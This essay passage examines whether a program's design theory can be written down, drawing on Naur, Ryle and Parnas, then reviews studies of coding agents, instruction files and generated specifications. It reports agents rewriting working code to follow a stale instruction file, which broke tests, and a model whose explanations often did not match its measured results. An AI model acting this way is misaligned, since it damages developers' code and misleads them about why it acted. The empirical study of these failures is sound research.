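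*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* criticizes this division, arguing that Collins blurs the line between knowledge and what there is to know. One of Henry's illustrations has this problem. He imagines a rash that comes and goes with a patient's temperature and antibody levels, and a machine that makes somatic knowledge explicit by measuring both. But before the machine existed, nobody knew those levels, tacitly or otherwise. Likewise, a log of every text that the clinic sends may contain facts that no developer ever knew. The log could be very useful, but keeping it doesn't write down any of the developers' theory.

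### If knowing how is knowing a fact

In *Knowing how* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. In their view, a person who knows how to swim knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. If they are right, a programmer's know-how consists of facts, and facts seem like things people can write down.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a simple objection. A swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes this, and it is true, but she would still drown. Supporters of the view often reply that to swim, she must know this fact under a "practical mode of presentation", a way of thinking about swimming that guides the swimmer's own movements. Critics suspect that this is just knowing how under another name. In *Against intellectualism*,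 Noë (2005) went further and wrote that Stanley and Williamson had given no reason to take their proposal seriously.

In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) considered another answer, that the beginner must know how she could swim in her present physical state, not just after lessons. In Ephraim Glick's counterexample, a good swimmer named Mary forgets how to swim, but her body doesn't change. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she can swim right now, but she too would drown.

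Carlotta Pavese's version is the most useful for thinking about documents because she compares practical knowledge to a computer program. A program breaks a task into operations that a particular machine can already execute. Similarly, a person thinks of a task practically when she thinks of it as a series of instructions she can already carry out. So the same instructions can give one reader practical knowledge and be useless to another, even if both understand every word.

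Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that know-how is knowledge of facts, that does little to show that documents can convey it. Stanley himself holds that people can't learn every fact from a book, because description alone can't supply some ways of thinking about things. One of his examples is a boxer who is poor at describing what he does. The boxer can still put his skill into words by boxing and saying, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw," but the sentence is informative only to someone who can see him.

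Programmers can point to examples in writing more easily than boxers can. A developer can write "Handle this the way the scheduler handles cancellations", and the reader can open the scheduler and look. This works whenever the reader has access to the example, and for much of a program's design the example is code in the same repository. It doesn't work for the receptionist's phone calls, or for anything else at the clinic that leaves no trace in the files.

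### Faking a rational design

If readers often fail to recover what is in a document, the document may simply be bad. Parnas and Clements took this possibility seriously in *A Rational Design Process* (1986). Like Naur, they thought that no software project follows an orderly sequence from requirements to finished code. Customers don't know exactly what they want, designers discover details halfway through that force them to go back, and the outside world changes. But unlike Naur, they concluded that programmers should fake an orderly process by writing the documents they would have produced if they had designed the program rationally. When programmers later change the program, they should revise the documents as if the change had been part of the design all along.

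Parnas and Clements compare this tidying up to mathematics. The first proof of a theorem often comes from a tortuous search, and mathematicians publish a simpler one because their readers want to understand the theorem and don't need to relive its discovery. Parnas and Clements make one exception, which is to record every design alternative they considered and rejected, with the reasons.

That exception bears on Naur's point that the alternatives to a program exist only in the programmer's understanding. The clinic's developers could write down one such alternative: "We considered a separate script for sick-day texts and rejected it, because it would need its own copy of the daily limit." But they can record only the alternatives that occurred to them, and a new demand may raise others.

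Parnas and Clements also have a plausible explanation for failures like group B's. Programmers who write documentation near the end of a project know the system so well that its main design choices seem obvious. They leave those out and record only the minor details they might forget. Their colleagues can use the result, but newcomers can't understand it. The missing information is very close to what Collins calls relational knowledge. Parnas and Clements propose writing the documents first. The team lists the questions each document has to answer, records each fact in exactly one place, and consults the documents while building the program, so it finds many of the gaps before a newcomer arrives.

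Parnas and Clements's main evidence is a requirements document that Parnas helped write in 1978 for the software of the A-7E, a military aircraft. Years after the software went into service, testers still used the document to choose their tests, and people planning changes used it to describe what they could and couldn't alter. This is good evidence that a careful document can stay useful, although it comes from people assessing their own method. It doesn't show that a document can replace the team, because Parnas and Clements don't say how much help those later users had from the original developers. They claim only that with good documents, new programmers don't have to depend "completely" on the old staff.

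### Examples and their readers

Premise 5 leaves out examples, which are one of the main ways that people learn what nobody has stated as a rule. Ryle himself says that a boy could learn chess without hearing or reading a single rule, by watching other people's moves and noticing which of his own they accept. Physics students learn to use Newton's law largely by working through problems about pendulums and planets. Written documents can contain examples too. The clinic's developers might keep a list like this:

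```
Where past requests went

- Texts when a doctor is ill: scheduler. A separate script
  would need its own copy of the daily limit.
- Flu invitations: scheduler. They can wait for the next batch.
- Login codes: sent directly. The patient is waiting for the code.
```

Suppose the clinic then starts offering video appointments, and wants to text patients a new link if the old one fails just before the call. One reader of the list notices that the patient is waiting, as with the login codes, and sends the link directly. Another notices that the text is about today's appointments, as when a doctor is ill, and puts it in the scheduler, where it may sit for an hour. Both can justify their choice from the list, the first because the patient is waiting and the second because sending the link directly might require another copy of the limit.

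Examples therefore have the same weakness as rules, because a reader has to judge how to apply them. But to use the list, she only needs to see that a failed video link is more like a login code than like a sick doctor, even if she can't say why. Most people who have waited for a login code would probably see it. The developers can then convey something that neither they nor she could put into a rule.

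Adding more text won't help some readers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a puzzle that Ryle adapted from Lewis Carroll. A student understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but doesn't see, as most people would without further help, that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a premise saying that if the first premises are true, then so is the conclusion. The student accepts this and still doesn't see it, so the teacher adds another premise, and this can go on forever.

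Whether a programmer's knowledge can be written down therefore depends on who will read it. Naur's premises support the view that no document could convey a program's theory to every reader, but not his conclusion that nobody could express it at all, because a reader who already sorts requests much as the clinic's developers do might need only three lines. Someone with less in common with them might need fifty examples and a colleague to point out her mistakes. The boy learning chess got such correction from the people he played with. A coding agent gets some of it from tests, but a test that only counts texts would still pass if a video link arrived an hour late.

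A team could test how much its documents convey by giving several readers the same list, asking them where a dozen new requests should go, and comparing their answers with those of the people who built the program. If a reader's answers matched, the list would have been enough for that reader and those requests, even if nobody could state the criteria. A coding agent could take the same test, and its score would depend partly on which resemblances it had learned in training.

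## Can a language model have a theory of a program?

Naur described a theory as knowledge a person has, "inextricably bound to human beings". If that phrase is part of the definition, a language model can't have a theory of a program. But he also described a theory by what someone who has it can do, such as explain the program, justify it and change it to meet new demands. A coding agent at least appears to do all of these. Programmers who admire Naur's essay disagree about whether appearing to do them is enough to count as having a theory.

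### Doing the work

Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back* on ratfactor.com, argues that a language model doesn't have a theory of a program. He relies on Ryle's comparison of a theory with a path on a farm. The farmer has to mark the ground, dig and fetch gravel to make the path, but can then stroll along it without effort. Similarly, people who have built a theory can easily talk through any part of it, but that talk isn't the work that built it. Dave thinks that a model gets only the talk, because its training consists of taking in what other people's work produced. He calls the appearance of a theory in its answers about a program an illusion.

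Ryle's comparison doesn't fully support this. He used it against philosophers who confused discovering something with explaining it afterwards, and he didn't think that everyone has to work out a theory themselves to have it. A few pages earlier, he wrote that an intelligent person who is taught a theory comes to have it too. A student who can solve new problems with Euclid's theorems has Euclid's theory, even though Euclid worked it out.

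Dave's argument is also about training, but a coding agent does more after its training ends. The agent that fixed the clinic's double reminders searched the code, found the cause, wrote a failing test and changed the program until the test passed. Nobody had worked on that bug before, so the agent wasn't just repeating the output of someone else's work on it.

In *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs*, Miller reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Following Ryle, he says that having a theory means being prepared to make many kinds of moves, and that stating the theory is only one of them, so no text or video is the theory. He concludes that "having a theory is something only a human can do". His argument shows that a document can't have a theory, since a document makes no moves. But an agent makes many moves, some good and some bad, and he gives no further reason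 why it can't have a theory.

The boldest version is e4b4.eu's *The Fundamental Misunderstanding Fueling the AI Coding Hype*, by a developer with eight years' experience. It calls agents "ontologically incapable" of replacing its author, which means no future model could either. But its reasons are about performance: models don't reliably do what the real world demands, can't justify their decisions by any consistent theory, and patch programs where they should reuse existing code. Better models might do better at all three. The essay even says its point still stands if readers replace "AI agent" with "low-skill contractor" throughout. Contractors can learn a program, so an argument that applies equally well to them can't show that models never will.

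### A theory that lasts one session

In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, Goedecke thinks that agents probably do build theories. One of his reasons is that they make changes that work. He admits this is inconclusive, since an agent might be matching the program to similar ones from its training, or building a small local theory good enough for one change. His other reason is that the process is visible in agents' logs, which are full of hypotheses about how the system works, attempts to confirm or refute them, and corrections. When he debugs something, he is usually racing one or more agents, and sometimes they win. He refuses to believe that anything could debug a million-line codebase without building a theory.

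A log is still text that the model produced, and a hypothesis in it might have little to do with why the next step worked. This is less likely in debugging, because running the code can contradict a hypothesis, and an agent that ignored the results would seldom find the fault. But an explanation of one fault is a small part of a theory, and Goedecke's experience suggests how much can be missing. He estimates that he rejects about 80% of what his agents produce, mostly after a quick look, because it doesn't fit his understanding of the system. About 10% ends up in a proposed change. He is only one developer, but he likes working with agents.

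Goedecke worries more that agents can't keep the theories they build. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains that a new run with the same prompt and a fresh copy of the same files repeats the same process with new random choices. In Naur's terms, a program that only agents maintain dies at the end of every session, and the next agent has to revive it. Given that, Goedecke finds it close to a miracle that agents do as well as they do.

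Speed is probably part of the explanation. Goedecke says that an agent now builds its theory in minutes, and few teams would mind reviving a program if it took minutes. But speed doesn't address Naur's worry that a revived theory may differ from the original. An agent working on Monday may decide that every text belongs in the scheduler, another on Tuesday may decide that urgent texts don't, and each will change the program to match its decision. Goedecke hopes for agents that can alter their own weights (the numbers set in training), or for contexts long enough to hold weeks of changes.

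An agent may have a theory of a program during a session even if it forgets the theory afterwards, just as a person can understand a proof one day and forget it the next. For Ryle, having a theory means having got it and not forgotten it, and an agent could meet that condition until the session ends.

### A theory outside anyone's head

Monperrus also starts from agents' lack of memory between sessions, but he argues, contrary to Naur, that the theory of a program must therefore exist outside their minds, mainly in its code. He sees this as an improvement because people can inspect code, run it and repeat the check months later, which they can't do with a theory in a programmer's head.

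However, the theory may not be in the code even if agents need it to be. Naur could accept that agents forget everything and conclude that their programs are dead. Naur and Monperrus also mean different things by knowledge. Both appeal to the philosopher Karl Popper, who placed theories and arguments in a "third world" apart from physical objects and mental states. Monperrus takes from Popper the idea of knowledge without a knower, such as the knowledge in a library. Naur cites Popper for objects in that world that are "unembodied", which presumably means that no book or program contains them. So Monperrus has shown that code can contain something worth having, but it isn't Naur's kind of theory.

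He also concedes that goals, values and the reasons behind a choice can't be run as code. Programmers have to put those in comments, names and documentation, which no machine checks. The code itself is checked only where somebody has written tests. In Monperrus's own workspace, agents had written every line of 41 repositories, and 33 of these had no test suite.

In *Holding A Theory*, the programmer Dominic Fox, writing as codepoetics, thinks the theory is spread among people, organizations, source files, documents and running systems, and that the code carries traces of it. He thinks a model lacks a theory of the program and so tends to extend the program in odd ways, but is "rather inhumanly good" at following the traces. Fox compares the model's position with that of Naur's group B, which had the information about the compiler but didn't know which parts of it mattered. He recommends making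 every part of a program a good example of how the whole should work. If he is right, the same agent should do better in a consistent codebase than in one where three teams left three styles, and researchers could test that.

Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, argues that a language model can't learn the theory of a program because using the model doesn't change it, so carrying the theory "remains entirely with the programmer". He built a language called notlob, in which explanation, code and tests are kept in the same file. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who liked Naur's view but held, in a passage that Miller quotes, that better documentation could communicate everything needed to maintain a program.

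Later in the same paper, however, Burke describes opening two chat sessions in which Claude acted as a critic of notlob, partly "to help hold the theory" of the language. Both critics found faults and suggested improvements. If a chat session can help to hold a theory, "entirely" is too strong. The model's weights stay the same, but the text in its context can apparently help to hold the theory for as long as the session lasts.

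### Explaining and justifying

Ryle focused on what people can do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* rejects the reading that he was a behaviourist, for whom the right behaviour would be all there is to understanding. A parrot that says "Paris" at the right moment doesn't know any geography. To tell it from a person who does, Ryle would have looked at more of the performance, such as whether the speaker notices mistakes, copes with variations and answers objections, rather than for some hidden process. Developers can test an agent the same way in each of the three areas where Naur thought a programmer's knowledge goes beyond the documents.

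One area is how the program relates to the world. An agent that has read the clinic's code can say that a row in `reminders` stands for a text to a patient, and its training covered a great deal about clinics, patients and phones. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) describe the knowledge of language models as "instrumental", meaning that it consists of abilities, and ask how much of people's "worldly" knowledge it includes.

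An agent did both well and badly on a small project of Burke's, which used astronomical calculations to date a poem traditionally attributed to Sappho. The agent pointed out that Python's standard libraries don't support BCE dates, and wrote a new module for them. But it also copied Burke's misspellings of two proper names, one of them the town of Mytilene, and accepted without comment his assumption about the direction of a mountain from that town. The model's training data very probably included the correct spelling, so the model had some knowledge of the world that it didn't use to question what the programmer had written.

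A theory of a program also covers why the program is the way it is. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested whether a model's explanations match its actions. Claude Opus 4.5 tried to make programs run faster by choosing among 12 compiler options, and to improve the training of neural networks by choosing among 24 settings. Each trial had ten rounds, and in every round the model had to explain why its choice should help.

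| Task | Choices that helped | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler options | 72% | 41% |
| Neural network training | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler trial, the model predicted that the program would run faster because of fewer cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program did become up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. In a training trial, the model correctly identified a change of training method as the cause of instability, but its remedy left the error 52% higher.

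Someone with a theory in Naur's sense can both act and explain, so failing at either counts against the model. But the experiment is limited. It covers two tasks and one model, which is now old, and an explanation counted as correct if the measurement it mentioned moved as predicted. Chacón Sartori thinks the percentages could be off by 10 to 15 points. He also cites a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson in which healthy people invented reasons for their own choices, so people do this too. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat a fluent explanation as proof of a theory. If a developer asks an agent why the clinic sends reminders 48 hours ahead, it may well give a sensible reason, such as that patients forget, even if the clinic actually chose 48 hours because of the waiting list.

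### Resemblances that nobody wrote down

The remaining area is meeting new demands. Naur argued that no rules or criteria can capture how a new demand resembles what the program already does. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar point about know-how and machines in 1972. Such arguments are a serious problem for a machine that works from rules somebody wrote. But a language model learned from a huge number of examples, as face recognition software does, and nobody gave it criteria for deciding which requests resemble a login code. The computer running the model follows exact rules of arithmetic, but those aren't criteria of resemblance that a person wrote down. Ryle's regress doesn't exclude models either, since they needn't consult a rule before each step.

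Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that a model's learned resemblances can amount to tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Roughly, Davies required an internal structure that has a describable meaning and the same effect across related cases. Suppose a model sends both login codes and replacement video links directly instead of through the clinic's scheduler. It might qualify if one internal state that stands for "the patient is waiting" affects both answers, but not if it has memorized the two answers separately. Budding sees preliminary evidence that some models meet the conditions, although according to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Davies denied that neural networks could. Researchers can look for such states inside a model, so at least this part of the dispute can be tested by experiment.

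So Naur's argument against rules allows that a model could recognize the right resemblances, but it gives no reason to think it will. Burke saw agents miss them repeatedly. Notlob's grammar file is supposed to define the language in one place, but many of the keywords ended up in separate Python code until he had them moved back. In a game based on a kind of mathematical diagram called a Petri net, the prose stated formal properties the game depended on, but the agent added no tests for them. He noticed the same neglect in four kinds of design file and had to step in each time. Group B made much the same mistake with the compiler. Burke adds that senior developers will recognize the pattern from human teams, which suggests these agents were behaving like newcomers. His cases are anecdotes, and he doesn't say how often agents got it right.

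### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are over testable predictions, such as e4b4.eu's claim that models can't justify decisions by a consistent theory. A researcher could ask an agent to defend the same design decision in twenty separate sessions, with a developer objecting in half of them, and count how often its reasons change.

Another test follows from Chacón Sartori's requirement that an action rest on the explanation given for it. Suppose an agent puts the sick-day texts in the scheduler and explains that a separate script would need its own copy of the daily limit. The developer then starts a new session in which the only change is that the phone contract no longer has a limit. If the limit was the agent's main reason, the agent should now be more willing to write the script. If it refuses just as often and gives a new reason each time, the original explanation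 probably had little to do with the choice.

No test result would persuade Dave or Miller that a language model has a theory of a program. Dave would see an agent that passed every test as a more convincing illusion, and Miller reserves theories for humans. Goedecke has some sympathy with that view as metaphysics, but he doesn't care whether correct answers about a system come from a "real" theory or a synthetic equivalent. He and Dave could agree about everything an agent does and still disagree about whether to call what it has a theory. Much of the dispute between Monperrus and Naur over whether code can contain a theory is also about how to use the word.

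Goedecke's usage is more helpful here. Naur introduced theories largely to explain why some changes fit a program and others damage it, and whether a change fits doesn't depend on who made it. By that standard, an agent can have part of a theory for the length of a session. How much of the theory it can have depends on what kind of knowledge the program requires.

### General and particular knowledge

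Training gives a model general knowledge, such as how schedulers usually work and what tends to cause duplicate messages. Particular knowledge concerns one program and its history, such as the fact that the monthly report counts the clinic's cancelled reminders. Naur thought general knowledge improves a programmer's theory, but the theory is always about a particular program.

Goedecke finds that agents do well with ordinary kinds of software, such as programs that mainly store and update records, and he can believe that they would struggle with something truly weird. One would expect this if agents relied heavily on general knowledge. Monperrus took 24,957 edits that Claude Code made to his own projects and traced where the distinctive names and numbers in them had first appeared. In 11.6% of the edits, at least one came from running a program. Another 31.4% contained some that came from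 existing files, but none from running anything. He attributes the remaining 57.0% to what the agent already knew.

That last figure overstates how much came from general knowledge, because it includes anything the agent took from the developer's request or from files it opened without using the command line. The figures also count all edits equally, although one edit that depends on knowing about the monthly report may matter more than fifty routine ones.

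Some knowledge is never written down. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, the sociologist Harry Collins and his co-author Thorne argued in 2026 that scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly through conversations in small, closed groups, and that language models can't currently access what those groups know. A team of developers that makes decisions over lunch is a similar group, though usually less closed.

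When a model lacks particular knowledge, it can fill the gap with whatever is typical. This works well for a typical program, but not always. Suppose two clinics run identical copies of the reminder program, with the same documents. One chose 48 hours because of its waiting list, and the other because patients forget. A patient at each clinic moves an appointment to tomorrow morning, and both clinics ask an agent whether to send the reminder now or skip it. The agent receives the same text from both, so apart from random variation it will give both the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them. A more capable model would do no better, nor would an experienced programmer with only the same files. Somebody has to tell the agent which clinic it is working for, usually in an instruction file.

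## Do instruction files help agents complete their tasks?

An instruction file could tell an agent that the clinic chose 48 hours because of its waiting list, but developers mostly write instructions without giving reasons. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular GitHub projects and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3% of them. The median project's instructions were 818 words long. In an average project, 52.6% of the statements were rules, 29.8% descriptions, and 17.6% references such as commands and pointers to other documents. Most projects gave at least one reason, but on average 74.0% of a project's instructions came without one, and only 10.8% of projects cited an incident or other evidence. These figures are rough because language models sorted the statements, and a human check agreed with how they separated rules from descriptions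 only about 82% of the time.

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) manually labeled 332 instruction files by topic. Testing came up in 75.9% of them, coding style and other implementation details in 70.8%, and the program's architecture in 68.1%. Security and performance were each in fewer than 15%. None of the 16 categories covers what the project's owners want or why. The closest is a general overview of the system and its main features, which 59.0% of the files had.

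### With a file and without one

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether such files help. They called their 138 tasks CTXBENCH and took them from 12 Python projects whose developers had written an instruction file. They added 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench from popular projects that have no such file. Claude Code, Qwen Code and two versions of Codex attempted every task once under each condition: with no instruction file, with a file that an agent had generated from the repository, and, on CTXBENCH, with the developers' own file. The percentages of tasks solved were:

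| Model | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, generated file | CTXBENCH, no file | CTXBENCH, generated file | CTXBENCH, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 Mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 48.8 | 48.3 | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

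Agents did slightly worse with generated files than with no file, but the difference could easily be chance. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the files had no effect, was 0.87 on SWE-bench Lite and 0.37 on CTXBENCH. Agents did 2.4 points better with developers' files than with no file, but with a p-value of 0.21, that could easily be chance too. The only p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 was 0.038, for the gap between developers' files and generated ones. It would not stay below the threshold after a standard correction for making four comparisons.

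Gloaguen and colleagues give this last gap as 7%, but that is relative to the lower average. The averages are 62.0% and 57.8%, so the gap is 4.2 percentage points. They report the other differences, such as the 2.4% gain over no file, in percentage points.

The four agents made 552 attempts on CTXBENCH under each condition. The percentages correspond to 329 tasks solved with no file, 319 with generated files and 342 with the developers' files. Of the 13 extra tasks solved with the developers' files compared with no file, 11 came from Qwen3-30B-Coder, the weakest model, while Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 solved four fewer. Perhaps weaker models need the help more, but one attempt per task isn't enough to show that.

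The files' effect on cost is much clearer. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH. Developers' files raised it by about 19%, based on the published costs for each model. The agents took more steps with a file, and the GPT models also produced more reasoning text before acting.

The comparison between developers' files and generated ones is imprecise because many developers start from a generated file and edit it. Zarzycki found some trace of a generator, a tool, shared text or an AI-assisted commit in the instructions of about a third of projects. Gloaguen and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on the files in their study, and it rated the developers' files as much less likely to be machine-written than the generated ones. The two groups did differ, but some lines in the developers' files may still have been generated.

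### Following instructions without succeeding more often

Agents do act on the files, so the results can't be explained by agents ignoring them. Agents used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when no file did. The pattern was similar for project-specific tools. Agents with a file also ran more tests and searched and read more of the code.

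That comparison matters because an agent can appear to obey a rule it would have followed anyway. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by withholding a rule to see what models did by default. Twelve models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of all the rules, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of those that went against their defaults. Every model did somewhat worse on the second group. Agents hardly ever used uv unprompted, so in that case the instruction file clearly changed what they did.

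But using uv does little to fix a bug. An agent that installs packages with a different tool can write the same patch and pass the same tests. Many rules in these files are likewise about how the agent works or what its code looks like, which the benchmark doesn't score.

Instruction files didn't meaningfully help any agent find the right code in fewer steps, even though eight of the 12 developers' files included an overview of the repository. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before it first opened or edited any file that the real developers had changed. For GPT-5.1 Mini, instruction files increased that number, partly because the agent searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes more than once, although the harness had already put its text in the context.

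The likely reason is that agents could already find the same information elsewhere. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the projects' other documentation, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. They left Claude Code out of this test to save money. A generated file can be useful in a project with no documentation, although it contains only what a model could work out from the repository.

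Other evidence suggests that even when rules help, their content may not be the reason. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of rules for coding agents, reports an experiment in which explicit prohibitions were the only rules that improved performance on their own, and rules picked at random did about as well as rules people had chosen. If that result holds up, some of the benefit may come from making the agent more careful in general, and better results after adding a rule don't necessarily mean that the agent needed that particular rule.

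### A second experiment, and newer models

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tried to reconcile these results with a study by Lulla and colleagues, in which agents finished faster when they had an instruction file. Khatri used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17 tasks from three Python projects, although Claude Code attempted only 15 of them. The agents worked with no file, with the developers' whole file in the prompt, or with a set of topic pages that they could open when they wanted. Each agent tried each task three times under each condition, which gave 288 usable runs:

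| Agent | No file | Whole file in the prompt | Pages on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is distinguishable from chance. Khatri estimates that the true effect is below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but the experiment was too small to support that firmly. Khatri calculates that it would have missed a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. Most tasks were either so easy or so hard that an agent got the same result every time. The pages on demand are also a poor comparison, because for two of the projects they contained at least ten times as much text as the instruction file.

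Khatri examines four attempts that nearly passed and concludes that the agents lacked skill in implementing the change, and that no fact in an instruction file would have made them pass. In one, the agent built a whole compiler optimization but introduced a bug, which fits that conclusion well. In another, the developers wanted the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. Khatri calls this a wrong design choice, but it could also be a failure to learn what the developers wanted, which one sentence might have prevented. But when Khatri reran the task with no instruction file, Claude Code passed two of three attempts, so the agent could probably have found the information without one.

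One line in the compiler project's instruction file did seem useful. It warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt. With the whole file in the prompt, it did so 2.44 times, and the average attempt fell from about 45 minutes to 34. Khatri noticed this only afterwards, in five tasks, and Codex showed no similar reduction. Still, the warning would plausibly help, because an agent can otherwise learn how slow the tests are only by running them.

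Tests with newer models haven't found a gain in success either. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave small purpose-built projects to four agents, including Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol. Their pass rate on hidden tests fell from 98.2% without an instruction file to 90.9% with one, almost entirely because Codex followed a rule that clashed with its tasks. The pass rate without a file was already so high that a file could hardly have improved it.

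### When the file is out of date

Agents' obedience becomes a problem when an instruction file is wrong, and these files do go out of date. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers mostly make small additions to them and delete very little. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify `print` for reporting progress, while every module used a logging library. They then asked Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol to add a feature.

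The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those.

Claude Code passed every test in all 80 runs, even though 86.4% of its choices went against the conventions in the code. If a correct instruction file had prevented all of those violations, the success rate would have been the same.

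Xu and Wu think the agents favor the instruction file over the code because the harness presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a sentence planted in a web page or a file can't take over the agent. Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report the conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped.

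This is an impressive result for one sentence, but the sentence was right only because the file was outdated in all 40 projects. A team switching from `print` to logging might update the file first and the code over the following months. An agent given Xu and Wu's sentence would then keep writing `print`. The agent sees the same mismatch between file and code in both cases, and which one it should follow depends on what the team intends. The commit history may help, since it shows which changed last. A reason in the file would be better, such as "We are moving to logging, so don't copy the old modules". Most instructions don't give one.

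### Goals that somebody had already spelled out

These experiments give fairly consistent results on whether instruction files help agents find code and follow conventions. They are much less informative about intent, mainly because of how the researchers described the tasks.

A model rewrote the CTXBENCH task descriptions while able to see the finished change, so they left little intent for an instruction file to convey. Descriptions of new features had to specify the inputs, outputs, errors and exact wording of any messages. A description of the clinic's double reminders written this way would probably state whether a patient who moves an appointment to tomorrow morning should get a reminder. An instruction file that explained the waiting list would then add nothing, because the description would already answer the only question the explanation could help with.

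The SWE-bench Lite tasks kept their original, vaguer descriptions. But those projects had no instruction files written by developers, so the agents could be given only generated ones, and a model can't recover the clinic's reason for choosing 48 hours from code that doesn't contain it. Khatri combined developers' files with the developers' own descriptions of their changes, which is closer to the right test. But the test was small, and the files were mostly guides to style, architecture and error handling. Khatri leaves open whether a file containing a fact the agent could not infer would help.

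The scoring has a similar limit. Gloaguen and colleagues edited the tests for 25 of the 138 tasks to accept any solution that matched the description. This is fair to the agents, but a file gets no credit for leading an agent to the solution the developers would have preferred. The score also doesn't count damage to the program's design.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) concludes from both experiments that such a test needs tasks where the file's instructions could affect the result. The effect of the clinic's rule against deleting reminders would show up only in a task where an agent might delete one, and only if somebody then checked the monthly report. To test the sentence about the waiting list, a researcher could leave the request as "Fix it", run the agent many times with and without the sentence, and check what happens to tomorrow morning's appointment. An average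 over ordinary bug fixes would provide almost no evidence about either instruction. Jarmak adds that a rule may be worth keeping because it prevents a rare disaster, even if it doesn't change the average result.

To check their method, Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the SWE-bench Lite task descriptions in the same way as their own and gave them to two of the models without any instruction file. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. The gains averaged about 15 points, compared with 2.4 for the developers' instruction files on CTXBENCH. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, and the descriptions may give away more than the goal because the model that wrote them could see the finished change. But it suggests that agents gained far more from a clear account of one change than from general guidance about the project. A developer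 requesting a change would have to write that account without seeing the finished code.

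## Can a written specification recover what a program was meant to do?

It is easier to describe a change clearly once it exists, because by then the developer has seen which questions came up and how the program handles them. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore waits until a developer and an agent have finished a coding session, then uses a language model to write a specification from the result. It tests the specification by asking another agent to build the same change from it.

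### Writing the specification afterwards

The model that writes the specification receives the finished change and the whole conversation, including the agent's tool use. It must first write three short sections of prose. "Intent and Rationale" covers what the change achieves, "Essential Design Decisions" covers behaviour that any other version must preserve, and "Undiscoverable Facts" covers what a programmer could not infer from the codebase, such as thresholds, external names and agreements with other systems. The model then lists requirements that a reviewer should be able to check without reading the code. It must leave out code, names and file paths unless they are essential and undiscoverable.

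For the session that fixed the clinic's double reminders, the result might look like this:

```
Intent and rationale
A patient who moves an appointment gets one reminder,
for the new time.

Essential design decisions
The old reminder stays on record as cancelled, because the
monthly report counts cancelled reminders.

Undiscoverable facts
None.

Requirements
- Moving an appointment cancels its old reminder.
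- If the new time is less than 48 hours away, the program
  sends the new reminder at once.
```

This is already useful, because it preserves what the agent learned about the monthly report.

The last requirement is more doubtful, because nobody at the clinic asked for it. Perhaps the agent's code just happens to send any overdue reminder, and the model listed this as a requirement as though someone had decided on it. Paltenghi and Chandra assume that what they can observe in a session, including the behaviour the developer accepted, expresses the requirements well enough. But a developer who typed "Fix it" and never thought about tomorrow morning's appointment did not choose this behaviour, even if they accepted the code.

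### The regeneration test

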